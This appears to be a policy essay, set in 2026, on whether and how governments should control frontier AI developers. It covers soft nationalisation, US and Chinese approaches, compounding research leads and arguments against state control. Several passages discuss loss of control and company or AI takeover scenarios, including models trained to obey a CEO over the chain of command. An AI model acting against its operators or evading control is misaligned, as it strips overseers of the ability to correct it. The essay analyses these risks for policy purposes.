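# Public control of advanced AI: the case for it, the rival institutional designs and the political problems they raise

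## What public control of AI means

Public control of AI means that a public body has authority over how developers build the most capable AI systems, who may use those systems and for what, regardless of who owns them. The systems come from a handful of frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Training requires very large amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. It produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A government can therefore seek control over AI through the companies and their staff, the chips, or the weights.

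In December 2026 the main frontier developers are all companies, and the three leaders are American. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by a firm that tests AI models, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 third. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. China's best-known models are Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. They are usually "open-weight", meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They trail the American models. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the strongest of them 46 points and the leading American model 58, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The gap in hardware is even wider. According to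 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the newsletter's November coverage, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Why governments take an interest

The plainest reason for public control of AI is that the two leading companies have promised their suppliers so much money that the failure of either would be a public problem, whatever its models can do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the two and counts about $895 billion of compute commitments at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November share offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

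The security reasons are more particular to AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch's offline tests, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are released, which gives officials a reason to examine models before release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper about a possible government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), also lists help with new biological weapons and shifts in the balance of power that could set off military escalation among the dangers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are also customers. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing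 Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

Another worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop them. This worry has grown with automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI systems, because it may speed up progress and widen leads. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes fears that AI could train its own more powerful successor as early as the summer of 2027. It also describes a report for California's governor whose proposals would let the state cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Tests of the models now on sale on ordinary work are less alarming. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)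 reports that six models were tried on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The first developer to automate its research might gain a lead so large that no rival could catch up or resist it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. The political fear is concentration of power, in which a small group in a company or government gains control that other people and institutions can no longer check.

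A country that has no frontier developer and only buys access to frontier AI depends on another government's decisions, and its own laws cannot change that. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a strategic asset that the developer's home state can withhold from other countries, for example through export controls.

### Ownership, command, release and profit

Arguments about nationalising AI often conflate four powers: owning a company, directing its research, deciding on release and access, and receiving its profits. A state can hold any one of these without the others, as the United States has shown. Its government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel without taking over the company's laboratories. It has also tried taking a cut of the revenue from certain chip exports, as Kalash (2026) notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, which requires no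 shares. In mid-2026 it had Anthropic restrict access to a model without owning any of the company. An ordinary defence contract lets it set a company's research task while private investors keep ownership. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, sees the Trump administration's interventions in private firms as a single evolving pattern, but for AI it is useful to ask which of the four powers each intervention transferred.

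The answer matters because the powers solve different problems. Non-voting shares would not let the public stop a dangerous release, and a right to block releases would not earn it dividends. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues from the history of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, that states end up claiming authority over strategic uses and leave the underlying science alone. On that view, ownership of AI companies is irrelevant. But the paper concedes that the precedent is imperfect because model weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. A state that waits to control the uses may therefore act too late.

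### From reporting to ownership

Nationalisation, strictly speaking, transfers a company's ownership and command to the state. Many forms of public control stop short of this. The Cairo Review's essay describes three stages before takeover, and *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists thirteen groups of policy levers, many with a precedent in American history. Sorting these levers by stage gives a scale from light to heavy control.

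| Degree of control | What the state gains | Typical levers | Precedents in Cheng and Katzke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of what a developer is building | Reports on large training runs, model testing, incident reports, officials stationed at the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Conditional permission | A say in whether training or release goes ahead | Licences, approval of large training runs, vetting of customers | Drug approval, arms-export licences |
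| Operational integration | A part in directing the work | Classified projects, security clearances, joint management committees | The War Industries Board, Lockheed's Skunk Works |
| Ownership | Shares, up to the whole company | Minority stakes, majority stakes, full buyout | General Motors in 2009, Conrail in 1976 |

The first two rows, pre-release review and licensing, are easy to confuse. In pre-release review, the government tests a model before its release, either by agreement or because the law requires it. Under licensing, the law forbids a developer to train or release a model without official permission. Officials who have only a right of review can learn that a model is dangerous but have no power to block its release.

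The bottom row does not always mean the heaviest control, either. A 5% stake without votes constrains a company less than a licence does. A "golden share", a special share with a veto over major decisions, can constrain the company tightly and cost the state very little. The state can also get most of the effect of a takeover without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that if a government project absorbed most of the available compute, no private company could train a frontier model, and the result would resemble nationalisation in practice.

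### Soft nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that Washington would gather all frontier research into an AI version of the Manhattan Project. Partly in response, Cheng and Katzke predicted in August 2024 that the government would instead pursue soft nationalisation, gradually increasing its control over privately owned companies through rules, contracts, security powers and pressure. They expected it to adopt one measure after another as its security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They were making a forecast and did not recommend any of these measures.

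They had three reasons for thinking a full takeover unlikely. First, American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and a takeover would remove the competitors, the incentives and the variety of approaches. Second, the practical and legal obstacles are severe. Google, Microsoft and Meta have built their frontier AI work into the rest of their business, and a seizure would destroy shareholder value and meet resistance in the courts and in Congress. Third, and most important, the government can probably get what it wants through less drastic measures. If reporting rules, export limits and security clearances keep dangerous capabilities from hostile actors, it is hard to see what government ownership would add.

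Events since have both strengthened and weakened the second reason. Buying all of Anthropic at November's closing price would cost $1.3 trillion, before any premium, but a partial stake has become easier to buy because the company is now listed. The more serious weakness is that all the reasons depend on the government weighing AI much as it weighs other industries. A government that believed a company was months from building a system that could overpower every rival, or escape human control, would not be deterred for long by share prices and lawsuits. Cheng and Katzke allow for this possibility and warn against relying on any single scenario.

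Their three scenarios show how the levers combine. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers with enormous salaries, and the US government restricts the researchers' movements, posts liaison officers in the companies and pays for joint research. In the next, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones, and the US response includes security clearances, government seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips. The state buys a company outright only in the last, set in 2035, after a biotechnology start-up accidentally discovers an AI method for designing bioweapons. Because that company is a start-up, none of the scenarios covers the takeover of a frontier developer.

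Readers of the essay objected to the term "soft nationalisation". One pointed out that most American industries are heavily regulated, yet nobody calls them softly nationalised. The word might also put off people who would accept monitoring under a plainer name. Cheng and Katzke largely agreed that the term doesn't suit the lighter measures. Usage has since shifted further. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses "soft" nationalisation only for equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals, so two people can oppose soft nationalisation while objecting to quite different policies.

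### Stages and triggers

The Cairo Review forecasts that public control will develop in stages. The first is visibility, through reporting, evaluation and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gains a say over some training runs and deployments, who counts as a trusted user, and the release of weights. The third is operational integration, in which companies run classified development streams, come to depend on defence contracts and give the state priority access to their capacity. Formal takeover becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis. The most likely outcome is an arrangement similar to the American defence industry, with private owners, public dependence and government priority in an emergency.

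Four triggers could push Washington into the third stage or past it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models, and the state then demands assured access and the right to override the company.
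- A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has joined frontier models to its weapons or intelligence systems, appears to threaten the American lead.

The stages have not come strictly in order. By the summer of 2026, parts of the second and third had arrived before the first was firmly in place. The US government was already using frontier models in classified work and had intervened in the release of one, but its routine testing of new models still relied on voluntary agreements. The first trigger had also been partly met, because Anthropic had itself withheld Mythos from the general public as too dangerous in the wrong hands.

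### How China steers its companies

The Chinese state already has the supervisory powers that Washington is still assembling, so it has less need for public ownership. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Developers must file and register their models with the authorities and comply with cybersecurity reviews and data rules. Ministries also issue informal guidance, and the Communist Party uses its own channels to pass on instructions that are not in any statute. The state decides who gets public compute, buys AI services on a large scale and sets the technical standards. The agency that supervises centrally owned enterprises has pressed them to invest in compute and form industrial partnerships with AI firms. Under this system, a company can stay privately owned and still work towards national plans.

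Beijing has a practical reason for stopping there. Its frontier developers rely on elite engineers, open research networks and commercial customers, and a company that answered mainly to officials might lose its best people and fall behind, however much compute the state gave it. A 2025 law accordingly reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work, whereas some American ones work closely with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

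Beijing might still take harder measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or in a war or acute crisis over Taiwan. It might also do so if leading developers moved their computing abroad to escape its control, or if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on firms with other priorities. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing, more party oversight and compulsory government access, and hold expropriation in reserve. Chinese fear of an American breakthrough would mirror the American fear of a Chinese one, so a step towards state control in one country can help bring about the same step in the other.

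### Five positions

People disagree about what governments should do with these powers. The R Street Institute and others who want to keep the state out argue that government stakes and profit-sharing carry the same dangers as outright takeover. Supporters of binding rules would leave the companies in private hands but impose legal duties on them, such as mandatory testing or licensing. Those who want a national project favour centralisation, which means merging several frontier projects into one under public command, and some call for taking the companies over, as Ackerman (2026) does in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Advocates of a public share want governments to build their own AI or to give citizens a share of the profits through a public wealth fund, a state fund that holds company shares and uses or pays out the returns. Those who think no single state can be trusted with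 the technology want either an outright ban on the most dangerous systems or international control, perhaps through AI counterparts of the nuclear inspectorate and the non-proliferation treaty, as in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

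## Why the case grows stronger as one developer pulls ahead

The argument for urgency is that a government's power over a frontier developer shrinks as the developer's lead grows, and that past some point the government can no longer recover it. If this is right, a government can't take its time choosing among these five positions, because it may not be able to correct a wrong choice later.

The argument goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises his reasoning. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether a lead of that length gives a project a decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on how fast the technology improves during that time. A project with that advantage could then form what he calls a "singleton",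 a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems. Bostrom also expected governments to react. Large powers that foresaw an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, might monitor or take over the leading projects.

Applied to a private company, the argument has four steps:

1. Competition restrains a developer only while it has rivals to whom customers, staff and governments can turn.
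2. Law restrains a developer only while the state is strong enough to enforce it.
3. A growing lead weakens both restraints.
4. The state must therefore have its controls in place before the lead becomes decisive.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how both restraints could fail together. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from hacking, fraud, propaganda and drones that use AI. While several companies sell models of similar quality, a police force can use one company's product against another's. If one company's systems become far better than the rest, only that company's own systems will be an adequate defence against them. The police and the armed forces would then depend on a single supplier. If that supplier had trained its models to obey its chief executive instead of the chain of command, the government would in effect be employing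 another power's agents. Alternatively, the company might sell nothing and use its best systems in-house to develop weapons.

### How six months become eighteen

Suppose two developers are six months apart. The leader reaches the point where AI systems do much of its research, and its progress becomes three times faster. The rival continues at the old pace and reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has done research that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. If the rival's research now triples in speed too, it stays six months behind by the calendar, but the capability gap has grown from six months' worth of research at the old pace to 18. More generally, the new capability gap is the calendar gap multiplied by the speed-up.

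The government falls behind as well. If officials take 120 days to review a model, a developer working at its former speed completes four months of research in that time. At triple speed it completes 360 days' worth, so even if the developer evades nothing, the officials' verdict concerns a system about a year behind the one in the laboratory.

A threefold speed-up is at the upper end of current estimates. METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. At twice the historical rate, the six-month lead in the example equals a year of research at the old pace, and the 120-day review equals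 eight months.

People also quote a speed-up of about ten times, but that is the speed-up in researchers' work, not in capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) derives it from METR's doubling. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if algorithms alone are to double overall progress, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Using it in the worked example in place of the doubling in capability would make the lead look five times too large.

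### The weakest step

The claim that a lead will keep growing until it overwhelms both rivals and the state is the weakest part of the argument. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's notes, pointed out that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method still does less research than the rest of the world combined, unless the method is good enough to make up for the group's size. He reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Frontier developers now have larger budgets, but by the same arithmetic, one that spent $100 billion a year would still need a hundredfold rise.

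The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that the leader could win even without a sudden jump. During the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate others. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains a mistake he later found in this argument. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows while the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same is true of AI developers only if each relies on its own ideas. If most new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks a great deal.

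His correction changes the worked example considerably. Suppose a share of the leader's extra progress reaches the rival at once, through publications, departing staff or theft.

| Share of the leader's extra progress that reaches the rival | Calendar gap when the rival automates its research | Capability gap, in months of old-pace research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 18 |
| Half | 3 months | 9 |
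| Nine-tenths | About 2 months | About 6.4 |

When nine-tenths of the leader's extra progress leaks to rivals, its lead hardly grows. The argument therefore depends on how much progress developers can keep to themselves, and they have good reason to try. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy preserves a developer's lead and also keeps the public from checking how large it is.

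Leaks help the rival but not the regulator. Even if the rival keeps pace, developers still get through what used to be a year of research during a 120-day review, because that depends on how fast they move, not on the gap between them. Several fast developers could stay level and keep competing while the law fell behind all of them. Part of the case for early public control therefore holds even if no single winner ever emerges. This matters because, by Cotra's account in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for two years.

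A lead in AI research threatens a state only once it turns into power over people and things. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring this by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in one calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. She suspects that many people who are not especially worried expect very capable AI soon but slow change in the physical world. If they are right, a government would have years to act against a company with much better software, and could cut off the land, electricity and chips that the company's data centres need. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight the state. He imagines it capturing the US government from within, through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and perhaps some underhand methods. This would take no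 new weapons, but officials, courts and voters would have to give way, and he only sketches his argument for it.

### When waiting stops paying

Many technologies have posed a milder form of this timing problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change a technology's course but knows too little about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

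With AI, waiting may not bring the knowledge it is supposed to bring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's private data, they did not publish these findings until 5 November, 113 days after the date they assessed.

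A government deciding whether to wait has to weigh what it might learn against the chance of losing its ability to act. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance that strong control will prove necessary. Lacking control when it is necessary does 100 units of harm, and imposing it when it is unnecessary does 5. Acting now then does 4 units of harm on average, because there is a four-in-five chance that the control was unnecessary.

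Now suppose that waiting three months would show for certain whether control is necessary. Waiting does harm only if control proves necessary and the government has meanwhile lost the power to impose it. If the chance of losing that power is *q*, the average harm from waiting is 0.2 × *q* × 100, or 20*q*, which is less than 4 as long as *q* is below 20%.

Three months of evidence will rarely settle so large a question. Let *r* be the chance that it does, and suppose that a government still in doubt after three months acts anyway. The average harm from waiting is then 20*q* + 4(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). The table gives the highest risk at which waiting is still better than acting at once, for a loss of 100 and for a loss of 1,000. The loss might be that much larger if a single winner could never be dislodged.

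| Chance that waiting settles the question | Waiting pays below this risk (loss of 100) | Waiting pays below this risk (loss of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 25% | 6% | 0.5% |

The case for waiting weakens as research speeds up, because each three-month delay carries more risk, and as capabilities get harder to measure, because each delay yields less information. If the risk began at 3% a quarter and doubled every quarter, a government in the middle row with a loss of 100 should wait two quarters and act at the start of the third, when the risk reaches 12%.

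Real forecasts can replace the invented risk, but only roughly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Spread evenly over the time left, 20% comes to about 3% a quarter and 50% to about 8%. If we pessimistically assume that such an explosion would always end the government's ability to act, and use the middle row again, both risks fall below the 11% limit for a loss of 100, although Kokotajlo's could exceed it if his estimate is much above 50%. For a loss of 1,000, both are well over the 1% limit. The decision therefore depends more on how much the government stands to lose than on which forecaster is right. Both forecasters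 agreed that a workable plan is needed in either case.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development in general. A single winner is not his main concern. His example is an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce it, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute. He identifies 15 developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible, and classifies them by how hard they would be to undo.

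| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Compute threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and "inference scaling" (running a model for longer to get better results) | Training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
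| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

All three developments in the group on dangerous models are nearly irreversible, and training such a model is the pivotal one. Eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to it. Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help build a more dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A government that ordered a developer to delete a model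 could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

Algorithmic progress also threatens the agreement, because it weakens the threshold even if everyone obeys it. Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Over two years, these rates compound to factors of 9 and 3,600, so a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or 28 at the fast rate, to train in the same time. Inspectors would almost certainly find a cluster of 11,000 chips but would be very unlikely to find every cluster of 28. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more computers under inspection each time. If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, these two-year reductions in compute would happen in one year.

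Automated research would also undermine Barnett's remedy for that erosion. He thinks governments could enforce limits on research partly by tracking researchers, since fairly few people can advance the frontier. That stops working once AI systems do the research. This part of his argument is the most relevant to a developer that is pulling ahead.

In another respect, concentration helps the government. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so officials know where to look. Bostrom noted in 2014 that authorities could monitor a very large project far more easily than a small one designed to be secret. A dominant developer may therefore be easy to inspect even as it becomes hard to control. The best time to set up inspections is while frontier work still needs sites too large to hide.

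Barnett does not estimate how likely any of the 15 developments is, and he admits that none has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act without waiting for clearer signals. But that reasoning would also have applied five years ago, so it does not by itself establish how much a government should give up to act now. The case is stronger for less burdensome measures. Most of Barnett's recommendations are of this kind, and none would halt AI development or transfer ownership of a company. He asks governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund monitoring technology, require developers to report what their models can do, and open talks between Washington and Beijing.

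### The danger of a rushed seizure

The same urgency could persuade a government to seize a company in haste. If a system is powerful enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, moving it from a company to the state does not remove the danger, because whoever controls the state at the time gains that power. One reader of Cotra's essay on companies and nations thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a government. The executive branch might then decide what values the models serve and when to release them, which the reader also saw as a concentration of power. In 2014, Christiano similarly thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources itself.

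Urgency is a much stronger reason for light controls than for a takeover. Suppose, in the invented example, that a takeover also carries a 5% chance that the government abuses its new power, with the same loss of 100. The average loss from acting now then rises from 4 to 9. If waiting three months has an even chance of settling whether control is necessary, the government should wait unless its risk of losing the power to act exceeds 27%, compared with 11% when there was no risk of abuse. The limit would be only 2% for a reporting rule that kept the option open equally well, carried no risk of abuse and caused a loss of 1 if it proved unnecessary.

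Supporters of early control can also argue that delay makes a rushed seizure more likely. A government that discovers a decisive lead late, with no inspectors, tested procedures or power to block a release, has few options except force. Cotra's own proposals stop well short of a takeover. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep the strongest systems for itself. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal safeguards against anyone secretly changing this. An outside body would verify compliance with both rules. The sales rule has a serious drawback, because it would force a developer to sell a model it had withheld as too dangerous, as Anthropic withheld Mythos. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but a tighter race would leave each of them less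 time for safety work.

Early controls can prevent a takeover, but they can also make a later one quicker and easier, because inspectors would already know where the weights are and officials could already block a release. The reply to the objection therefore holds only if the law that creates these powers also limits how the government may use them, and if the courts and the legislature can still enforce those limits once the government has the strongest systems.

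## The case for keeping the state out

One response to the danger of an unchecked government is to deny it control of AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the fullest case for this in June 2026. He argues that "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and what he calls the "soft" kind both rest on the false premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralised experiment. He agrees that AI may become the most important technology of the era, and for that reason wants no single authority to direct it. He thinks broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations are more sensible answers to people's worries about AI than nationalisation.

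David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", fears surveillance and censorship most. In response to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies, he warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks wrote that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should worry more about a "Central Government AI" that could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. In August he said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself believes it is "too powerful to centralize".

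### Officials and innovation

Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try many designs and competition shows which work. A government that part-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow. Companies would then focus on pleasing officials. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Carter later brought Kahn in to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and prices, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers.

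One version of this argument is that regulation might itself create a single winner. Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, told Congress in 2024 that he feared a government monopoly on advanced AI but thought a "government-empowered oligopoly" more likely. According to Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Such exemptions protect start-ups but don't help the second-placed frontier developer, which has to keep up with the leader if no company is to win outright. That developer would at least carry the same regulatory burden as the leader.

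The evidence from China poses problems for both sides. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks blamed America's policy reactions to AI when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier in July. But Kimi was developed under China's system of state steering, so its success is poor evidence that supervision stops innovation. Its success is more consistent with Thierer's objection to state ownership, because China's system leaves developers in private hands. The journalist Kahn also points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there faces more rules than a frontier developer does under federal law.

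The innovation argument is therefore strong against officials choosing research directions but weak against safety rules. It has little force if a single developer wins, because the benefits Thierer describes come from competition. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and the success of competitive markets doesn't show which would be worse.

### Power spread among many

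Sacks had set out the case for dispersal a year earlier, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. The leading models had similar scores and their developers kept overtaking one another, whereas believers in a rapid take-off had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind. Sacks welcomed this competition because he thought the likeliest AI dystopia was one in which corporate and state power combined, and that having several strong private companies made this harder. His case for leaving the industry alone depended on the state of the market at the time, since he also wrote that the situation could change and that a winner-take-all market would be more likely to end in Orwellian control.

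Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give economic reasons to expect that situation to last. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two. They argue that AI is not one, even though training a frontier model is very expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Their reason is that an equally good model costs far less to train six months later. Capability rises slowly as developers add compute, and better algorithms keep cutting the amount they need, so followers can catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost.

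Goldstein and Salib also do not expect the leader's larger user base to lock in its advantage. Social networks grow more valuable with each user, and AI developers once seemed to benefit similarly from users' data. Progress now depends more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in virtual environments that engineers build, than on that data. Goldstein and Salib defend a little market power as a reward for innovation, much like a patent, and suggest that the best remedy for now may be to do nothing.

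However, followers need access to the leader's work to catch up quickly. One method is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A leader that kept its best model in-house would close off that route. Followers could still learn from published ideas and departing staff, but a six-month delay matters more once research speeds up.

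Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, is the best recent defence of dispersal and confronts this problem. In it, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, argues that no superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, so safety has to come from a balance of power. He reasons that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they didn't deserve to win, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He makes the same argument about computer security and business. On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

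Zuckerberg concedes that self-improving AI could upset the balance. Such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of power, and so outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. A system *g* times as efficient as all others would do this once its share of compute exceeded 1/(1 + *g*), which is about 9% for a tenfold gain and 1% for a hundredfold one.

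Zuckerberg offers two possible solutions. Several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time, although he doubts that anyone could rely on the resulting systems being benevolent. He would prefer Meta and like-minded companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the significant majority of it to people's own goals. But having most of the chips may not give people most of the power. If a fifth of all compute went to self-improvement and the hundredfold gain stayed within that fifth, it would have 25 times the effective compute of the other four-fifths. The plan works only if ordinary users' agents quickly receive the improved software too, and Zuckerberg proposes no law that would make a developer share it. Cotra's rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would do so, but it would require the state involvement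 that Zuckerberg distrusts.

Zuckerberg's examples also assume that defence keeps up with attack. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares the technology to the dragons in a television series where a ruling house splits and both sides keep their dragons. Opposing lawyers check each other because a judge decides the case, and armed rivals have nobody in that role. The assumption is even harder to defend in biology. Amodei fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. Giving everyone the same model would not balance attack and defence there. Zuckerberg would respond by controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He would also adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerged, but that may not be enough if the first one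 is severe.

### Leverage over speech

People increasingly learn about the world through AI systems, so whoever can put pressure on a developer can influence what people read. Thierer argues that a government stake gives officials more ways to apply that pressure. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts roughly 20 private companies in which the administration holds some kind of stake (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). An official with similar influence over an AI company could ask it to change how its models discuss an election or a war.

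R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China* argues that censorship makes a model less trustworthy in general, not only on the taboo questions it is trained to lie about or dodge. If that is right, competition gives users some protection, because they can compare answers and move to a better model. They lose that protection if one company supplies everybody.

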